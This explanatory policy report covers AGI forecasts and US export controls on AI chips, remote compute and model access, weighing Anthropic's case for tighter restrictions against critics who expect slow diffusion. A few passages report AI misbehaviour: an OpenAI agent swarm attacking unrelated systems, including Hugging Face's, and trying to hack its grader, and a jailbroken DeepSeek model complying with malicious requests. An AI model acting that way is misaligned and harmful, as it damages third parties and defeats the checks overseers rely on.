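# How close AGI is, and what that means for restricting rival states' access to AI

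## What AGI means and what kinds of access states restrict

Access restrictions are rules or company policies that keep a rival state's organisations from some part of what they need to build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Since October 2022 the United States has used export law to keep Chinese organisations from obtaining the advanced chips used to train and run AI models, and the machines that make those chips. In November 2026 it extended the controls to data centres abroad that rent computing power, or "compute", to Chinese companies. American AI companies decide for themselves which countries may use their models.

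Much of the case for tighter restrictions rests on a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Proponents expect AGI within a few years and think the first country to build it will gain a large, perhaps permanent, advantage. Critics doubt that AGI is that close, that it would bring such an advantage, or that export controls could secure one.

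### AGI and related terms

People who forecast AGI differ on how capable a system must be to qualify. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, in which a system would have to arrive at general relativity knowing only what physicists knew in 1911, something few humans could do.

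Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, sets a much lower bar. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of specialists and forecasters with strong track records about AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. This standard is far more demanding, because AI would have to outperform nine in ten lawyers at law, nine in ten accountants at accounting, and so on. AI that fell short in even one occupation would not yet meet it.

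Forecasts differ with the definition of AGI. Digg, a news site, reported in November 2026 that Legg puts the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, while the institute's median expert, assuming that its milestone arrives this century, said 2050. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about the pace of progress, since these are different forecasters. But one person could hold both views without contradiction because they concern different milestones. If one adviser tells an official "AGI by 2028" and another says "AGI by 2050", they may be using different definitions.

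Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), a commentary on chip controls, uses nearly the same definition. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could in principle cause such a transition without matching humans at everything, and AGI might not cause one for years if companies and armies were slow to adopt it.

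US official documents now use "superintelligence" in a different sense. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), although the term already had an established technical meaning (Croxton 2026, *'Super Intelligence'*). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). An "advanced SI semiconductor" in a US regulation is therefore just an AI chip, and the phrase implies nothing about how close superintelligence in the older sense is.

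### What a state or company can withhold

A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, comes at the end of a long supply chain. Governments and companies can cut a rival off at six points along it. In order from factory to user, they are:

- Chipmaking equipment, the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, requires licences for sales to China and revised those controls in December 2024 with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Netherlands and Japan, home to other leading toolmakers, have controls of their own.
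- Chips. BIS refuses licences for the most advanced AI chips and considers some weaker ones case by case. The Chinese government also limits which American chips its companies may import.
- Remote access, meaning the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network without owning them. BIS has controlled this since November 2026 through conditions on the chips that go into such data centres.
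- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Developers restrict them by keeping them on guarded servers, although some publish theirs as "open-weight" models that anyone may download.
- Use of a hosted model. The customer sends requests to the developer's servers and gets answers back without ever holding the weights. The developers set the limits here: OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their models in China.
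- Outputs. A developer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one so that it gains similar abilities, a technique called distillation. AI companies forbid this in their terms of service and try to detect and close the accounts of customers who do it.

American export law covers the first three of these and has largely left the others to companies. The legal reason for hosted models is that BIS has long held that a company does not "export" software when it lets foreigners use it on an American server, provided they cannot download it and receive no code or controlled technology, as the law firm Wiley Rein explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

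### US controls from 2022 to mid-2026

The first of the current controls, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, covered advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and chipmaking equipment. The historian Chris Miller, whom Brookings cites, traces the controls to the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Researchers had found that language models improved steadily as developers increased data, model size and compute. These "scaling laws" suggested that whoever controlled the chips could slow a rival's AI development.

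The original rule covered only chips that combined fast processing with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions with slower links for Chinese buyers. BIS ended this workaround in October 2023 with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. It also required licences for shipments to companies in other countries whose parent companies are Chinese.

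In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS went much further with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that sorted countries into tiers, and it added the first US export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did.

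The US then loosened its policy on direct sales. In December 2025 Trump announced that the government would license exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a capable chip but much slower than the company's newer Blackwell B300. BIS put this into effect in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips. The Federal Register sets out the conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. Production for China may not divert foundry capacity from American orders, and the buyer must screen its remote users. The US government also takes 25% of the sale price. Brookings noted that no chips had shipped under the policy by late February 2026, because American security reviews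 and Chinese import rules were both unsettled.

In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to sell chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. This requirement predated the Diffusion Rule and remained in force after the rule was dropped. It did not cover chips that others owned and rented to Chinese-owned companies.

### The rule of November 2026

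BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, so a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could lawfully rent the same chip in, say, Malaysia. The practice became a political problem in the autumn of 2026 with the case of Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that supplies compute to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

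Days later BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency collects comments. It took effect on 19 November. In the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the rule was meant to bring remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments, and credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with drafting it.

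The main new control requires companies to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of compute to certain customers. Those customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or Cuba. BIS reviews applications case by case.

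"Significant" means a total of more than 12,000,000 TPP, in one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. The largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule therefore does not apply to small rentals but covers anything near the scale at which developers train frontier models.

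BIS has attached the licence requirement to the chips and their use, which is narrower than treating remote access itself as an export, as some news accounts describe the rule, among them AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Wiley Rein reads the rule as greatly narrowing the old exemption for cloud computing but not completely reversing it. The difference may be small in practice, because the requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. An operator that bought chips for other customers and later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold needs a licence at that point. Operators that were already doing so before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face future export restrictions.

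The one sizeable exemption from licensing is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. BIS considers these less dangerous than other advanced AI. But the chips that run a recommender system can also train a language model, so the exemption works only to the extent that the data centre knows what its customer is doing.

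A second part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and BIS has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

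The rule also tightens checks on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A Chinese company that cannot buy a finished AI chip might design one and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea manufacture it. Since January 2025, therefore, foundries and the companies that package chips have had to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists three ways to overcome the presumption:

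- a designer on a US list of approved or authorised companies attests that the chip falls below the performance limit;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, and verifies its transistor count;
- an approved packaging company verifies the count.

The November rule removes some of these options for chip designers that are not on the US list, depending on where they or their ultimate parent companies are located. Lee Hyung-doo (2026), in the Korean-language *US Closes 'Fast Track' for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia*, says the rule targets Chinese companies that obtain advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, and reports worries that it will also hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

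BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in the same document that tightened controls on compute. The repeal removed the rule's export classification for model weights, which was the only American export control written specifically for them.

The rule was still in force, unamended, in early December. Gonzalez (2026), in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*, mentioned no change to it on 3 December. Two days later, AIAIAI.FYI relayed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that customers and suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule's release. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the threshold and over what it calls "contestable assertions" in the rule about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Congress may also act.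 The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed others that would let Congress review chip licences, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

### Why the date of AGI matters to these choices

Access restrictions delay a rival, but they also have drawbacks for the state that imposes them. American companies lose sales in the world's largest chip market, and Chinese buyers turn to domestic suppliers, which improve as they gain business. Whether the delay is worth these drawbacks depends on what happens during it.

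Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that the right policy depends on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence "or plateau for an extended period". If superintelligence is achievable and hard to imitate quickly, they wrote, the United States should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings agreed that the choice depends on the forecast, but held that progress had stalled and that looser sales of H200s therefore made sense. Later advances in 2026 have made its claim of a stall out of date, but not its argument that a stall would justify looser sales.

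The expected date of AGI also affects which kinds of access are worth withholding. Suppose that a ban on chipmaking equipment takes five years to reduce a rival's supply of compute, while a ban on renting chips takes three months. If AGI is two years away, the equipment ban comes too late to affect who builds it first, but the rental ban may matter a great deal. If AGI is twenty years away, both bans take effect in time, but the rival has two decades to build an industry that needs neither the equipment nor the rented chips. A near date favors restrictions that act quickly. It supports slow ones only if arriving later still hurts the state that reaches AGI second.

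## The case that AGI is near and restrictions must tighten now

Some supporters of tighter restrictions expect transformative AI by about 2028 and think the United States has only a short time to secure its lead over China. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes the most detailed version of their argument in *2028* (2026), a policy paper it released in May. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since added that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if it also holds back China's.

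### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Transformative AI will probably exist by 2028.
2. China has the engineers, energy and data to build it but lacks compute.
3. AI does more and more of the research that improves AI, so the country with more compute improves faster and its lead grows.
4. The country that leads in such AI gains military and political power over the others.
5. Each month of Chinese access to American chips and models therefore does more harm than the month before.

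Anthropic's milestone is what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," roughly millions of copies of a system that surpasses leading human experts in most fields. This is a much higher bar than Legg's Minimal AGI. Anthropic expects it soon because models keep improving predictably as developers add compute and data, and because developers now use AI to build the next models. The company gives no probability for the date.

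Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese factories cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and cannot yet mass-produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Executives at Chinese AI companies have also named scarce compute as a main constraint.

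Anthropic puts the American lead in models at only "at least several months". If compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks, America's large lead in compute should have produced a larger lead in models. Anthropic's explanation is that Chinese developers get around the controls by smuggling in chips, renting others in Southeast Asia, and training their models on the outputs of American ones. A sceptic could take the same figures as evidence that compute matters less than Anthropic thinks. If Anthropic is right, Chinese models should fall further behind once the United States stops these workarounds. The November 2026 rule on remote access, whose grace period ends in February 2027, will be an early test.

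The third step answers the common objection that a chip shortage will push Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Anthropic replies that finding better methods also takes compute, since a developer with more chips can run more experiments. Automating research would strengthen this effect, because a company whose researchers are AI models can have only as many as its chips can run. AI models already write 80% of Anthropic's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

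Anthropic argues that AI could replace the large numbers of people authoritarian governments have always needed to watch and punish their populations. It also says militaries could put a new ability, such as autonomous targeting, into use within "weeks, not years" of a model acquiring it. As an example, it cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and combines software vulnerabilities without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic says, the Chinese government would have had first use of it. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials as well, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in other technologies.

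Critics dispute this step most. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends on how widely a country uses a technology, and that widespread adoption takes decades. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI but calls the claim of military domination "an incomplete link chain", because drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and trained units. This objection applies to Anthropic's claim about weapons but mostly not to its example of software vulnerabilities, since a cyberattack needs little manufacturing.

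If a Chinese developer always trails by six months, and American models improve three times as fast in 2028 as in 2026, that lag will leave it three times as far behind in ability. But a leak that lets it catch up by one month will also gain it three times as much ability. If AI has by then taken over most AI research, the developer can use those gains to improve its next model faster. Supporters therefore describe a closing window. They want the leaks closed before automated research takes off, because Chinese developers would otherwise enter that period with enough compute and strong enough models to speed up their own progress.

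Governments may not act in time. Amodei wrote in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that early government actions on AI were at least a year behind the technology's progress.

### Earlier versions

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical article in The Cairo Review, says that American policy from the first chip controls in 2022 was shaped partly by the belief that the first country to reach AGI would win a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and expected automated researchers to compress a decade of progress into a year or less. At that pace, he argued, a lead of even a few months could be decisive in war, and a lead of a year or two would leave time to make the systems safe. His main worry was that American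 AI companies guarded their model weights and research secrets so poorly that China could steal them.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, apparently at much lower cost, and many commentators concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei argued the opposite in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as quoted in a ChinaTalk interview. According to extracts on the website AI for Less Suffering, Amodei also wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A company could train a model like DeepSeek's with far fewer chips, so DeepSeek's success did not show that China could build that more advanced AI.

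ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces the central comparison in Amodei's essay. If China obtained millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with very powerful AI in both the United States and China. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least temporarily. Amodei did not expect a bipolar balance to last, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and already had a larger industrial base. He therefore considered even parity dangerous, which makes the case for controls much stronger than if the United States only needed to avoid falling behind.

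### The two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper turns this comparison into two scenarios. In the first, the United States has tightened its controls, and its models have a growing lead of 12 to 24 months over China's. When American companies release a much more capable model in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer networks. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in a small group of autocracies. The American lead attracts allies and skilled researchers, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI safety and trade.

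In the second scenario, the United States has failed to stop the leaks in its controls or has loosened them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Under a government programme called AI+, China puts its models to use faster than the United States does, and so gains more even though they are slightly weaker. Its hackers have broken into more of the critical infrastructure of the United States and other countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, offering cheap models on older Chinese chips. China can spare these chips for export because it meets some of its own needs with American ones, which it buys under licence, smuggles in or rents abroad.

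In the second scenario, the gap between American and Chinese models is about the same as Anthropic's estimate of the gap in May 2026, but AI can do more. The scenario is therefore more a claim that the present gap will no longer be enough than a warning that China will catch up further. The blog post that introduces the paper puts the danger more strongly and describes China "even overtaking America", which does not happen in the scenario.

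Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or which countries develop the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, or how well countries put AI to use in business and government;
- global distribution, or whose chips and models the world economy runs on;
- resilience, or which countries stay politically stable as AI changes their economies.

It considers intelligence the most important front, partly because better models win more users. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more cheaply abroad. Chip controls help mainly with intelligence. They may also help the US compete in foreign markets, since China has fewer chips to export when it is short of them. They do nothing to make American companies, agencies or armed forces use AI well.

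Anthropic also says a larger lead would make AI safer, because in a close race companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

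The paper recommends three sets of policies. The first is to close gaps in the compute controls, with tighter rules and larger enforcement budgets to stop chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, and sales of chipmaking equipment that the present rules miss. A study it cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened these restrictions. The second is to stop distillation, for instance by making it explicitly illegal to harvest a model's outputs through fraudulent accounts and by helping American companies share information about such attempts. The third is to promote exports of American AI so that foreign customers do not come to depend on Chinese systems.

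The BIS rule of November 2026 already meets much of the request on foreign data centres. Limits on chipmaking equipment act too slowly to do much before 2028, but they make sense in Anthropic's plan because the company does not think the competition will end when transformative AI arrives. Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" can falsely suggest a finish line.

### Slowing down without losing the lead

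In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

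The essay proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each leading AI company gives outside experts the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with government help where competition law or other rules stand in the way.
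3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Competition with China limits the second step, because American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese ones, Amodei wrote (quoted and criticised in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed more than that, Chinese developers would pull ahead, and he thinks they would either lose control of their systems or use them to dominate democracies militarily. In the essay, he therefore asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also calls for action against distillation and for better security at AI companies.

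A second purpose of export controls is to give researchers more time to work on safety. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. That lead is too short for the slowdown he wants, while the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure would be roughly enough. But if American companies used a whole year's lead for safety research, they would reach transformative AI at about the same time as China, and the United States would lose the head start that the first scenario depends on.

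In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to put the plan into practice. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. It would also impose a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors with no human involvement. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models, so that each new model could not immediately speed up work on the next. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it.

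Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of the waiting period with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Such a delay would fit within a lead of 6 to 12 months but use up a good part of it. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than any US lead, and so would probably require a deal with China.

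Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and has put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If, as Häggström supposes, there were six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and dangerous levels of ability, the waits would add up to 84 days.

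The November essay keeps the third step, talks with China on AI safety, but pairs it with "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the November essay backs three bills: the MATCH Act (on allies' sales of chipmaking equipment), the AI OVERWATCH Act (on congressional review of chip licences) and the Chip Security Act (on tracking chips after sale).

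Chinese commentators see a contradiction in trying to cooperate with China and contain it at the same time. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer whom Stan quotes, said that Amodei accepts the need to work with China while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. Anthropic holds that talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. Some American hawks oppose the proposed slowdown itself, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

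### Supporters outside the AI companies

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, argued for tighter chip controls in a January 2025 newspaper article he wrote with Amodei. In the September essay, Amodei cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning about the danger of a Chinese lead in AI. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman support the conclusion only if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy.

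Others accept only part of the argument. Chris Miller thinks chip controls have slowed China's progress, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. His view does not depend on AGI arriving by 2028. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, supports the three bills even though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Lifland would first pause AI research and seek an agreement with China, and would try to slow China down only if the talks failed.

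### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics point out that Anthropic would profit from the restrictions it requests. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance noted that the company competes with Chinese open-source models. Shultz describes distillation, which lets competitors offer similar models more cheaply, as a commercial concern rather than a national security threat. Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028 would also be very good for its business, since Chinese companies would have almost no customers outside a few autocracies.

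Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues more broadly that the public cannot rely on AI companies to restrain themselves. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarked that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. This is a reason for government rules more than an argument against export controls.

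Amodei has answered such charges in general terms. The September essay acknowledges accusations of hype and "regulatory capture", or using regulation to benefit one's own company, and maintains that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". The November essay adds that the company has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, the company had little to gain at that point from weakening Chinese competitors. But four months later, Anthropic warned in its own paper that cheap Chinese models could win a "rapidly growing segment of the global economy".

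Companies on the other side of the debate have commercial interests too. Parekh recounts that Jensen Huang, a founder of Nvidia, opposed Amodei on China throughout the year. Nvidia loses sales whenever the United States tightens its chip controls.

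## The case that AI will change power slowly and tight restrictions backfire

Opponents of tighter restrictions make three arguments, often in the same article. The first is that AI progress is levelling off, which would leave the United States no decisive advantage to protect. The second is that economies and armies take decades to absorb a new technology, however capable it is. The third is that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to make its own and gives up the influence that comes from supplying them. The fast progress of 2026 is evidence against only the first argument.

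### The claim that progress has levelled off

Brookings argued for looser chip sales in February 2026, mainly because scaling up models seemed to have "hit a wall". It said larger models were bringing only modest gains on some benchmarks, and future progress would come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

Brookings also argued that the leading models had become hard to tell apart. It cited the industry analysts Paul Kedrosky and Mary Meeker, who regard them as commodities that differ only in price and ease of use. The Chinese company Zhipu had used only Chinese chips to build GLM-5, a model with similar coding abilities. A chip ban would therefore shut American suppliers out of a huge market to protect a lead worth little.

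The next ten months disproved the premise about a wall. By April, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. As Dwarkesh Patel recounted in an interview with Jensen Huang on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic gave American firms time to repair their systems before releasing it more widely. In September, Amodei reported that progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Brookings had also treated better coding tools as mere applications, but AI companies use them to build their next models, so better tools lead to better models.

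The claim that models are hard to tell apart has held up better. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks and became the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena, a site that ranks models on coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But the Brookings argument depends on both premises. If Chinese models stay close to American ones while both improve quickly, China gains more dangerous abilities each year, which is what Anthropic fears.

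David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, made a narrower claim in August 2025. In a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he accepted that AI was improving strongly but denied that the leading model was improving itself and leaving the others behind in a "rapid take-off". Companies kept overtaking one another, which should be impossible once one of them has taken off. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. But AI did much less of the research in August 2025 than it does now, so the pattern may not last.

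### Slow diffusion through economies and armies

Jeffrey Ding's argument concerns diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, and does not depend on laboratory progress slowing down. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examined more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took several decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communication, transport and logistics, and less through new weapons.

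In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a late May 2026 issue of the ChinAI newsletter, Ding used this history to criticise Anthropic's 2028 scenarios. Anthropic bases its claim that an army could field new AI abilities within weeks on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the time needed to develop and test equipment has shrunk to weeks. Ding replies that there is much evidence that people have overrated AI's role in drones. Updating a drone within weeks is also a much smaller task than reorganising an army around AI.

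In Anthropic's worse scenario, China also puts AI to use faster than the United States does. Ding thinks China's record suggests it would be slower. China has large cloud computing companies, such as Alibaba Cloud, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding adds that the US military probably leads the world in getting private technology firms to help it adopt cloud computing. In a forthcoming paper, Ding finds that China uses technologies, facilities and staff that its army and industry could share much less efficiently than the United States does.

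Cloud computing is a sensible comparison, since many companies access AI models through it. Still, it is only one technology, and the Chinese government is now trying to spread AI through its AI+ programme.

Ding's other objections to the paper include:

- The date keeps moving. Anthropic's paper gives a date a year or two later than Amodei's forecast of January 2025. Ding jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away".
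- The American and Chinese AI industries are not separate. Perplexity, an American startup, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.
- Chinese technology may not spread authoritarian rule. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance who expect exports of Chinese internet infrastructure to have little effect on repression in countries whose governments are not already authoritarian.
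- It is unclear whether the Chinese government would get first use of a model like Mythos. Ding sees "some validity" in this claim, because Chinese rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might apply. But the rules leave open who must report and how serious a flaw must be.

The predicted date for AGI has moved, which is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts. This does not show that AGI is far away, and models improved quickly while the date moved.

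Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect similarly slow change. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which transforms society as fast as people and institutions adapt. An article on the publisher O'Reilly's website welcomed the essay for challenging the idea that AGI is imminent, an idea the article says has shaped government policy as well as investment.

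*AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation by Narayanan on the World Bank's website, divides the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some people start to use the product, for instance to make simple apps of their own, and others gradually adapt their habits and organisations to it. Fast progress in the first stage need not speed up the rest. Tests of a model measure what it can do, not whether products built on it are useful.

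In a follow-up guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. They think a middle ground between the two is hard to find. In June 2026 they still described AI in the newsletter as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". If they are right, a Chinese model that matched the best American one would do little at first to change the balance of power, because Chinese companies and agencies would need years to make full use of it.

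#### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

The historical record could be a poor guide to how quickly companies adopt AI, because AI could do some of the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but a capable AI agent could rewrite a company's old software, train its staff and plan the change to new ways of working. If AI also did the research that improves AI, each new model would be better at this work, and adoption might speed up along with invention.

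Ding accepts that recursive self-improvement could have this effect but doubts that it would be fast. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code. Their main job became designing the agents' working environment, setting incentives and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding argues that if three engineers at an AI company had to reorganise their work this much, an entire economy or army will need a long time to do the same.

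One reader of the newsletter replied that Ding had given recursive self-improvement a single sentence and had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short period. The OpenAI experiment shows that AI created new work for people at an early stage, but better models might need less supervision and do some of the cleaning up themselves, so the experiment does not settle the objection.

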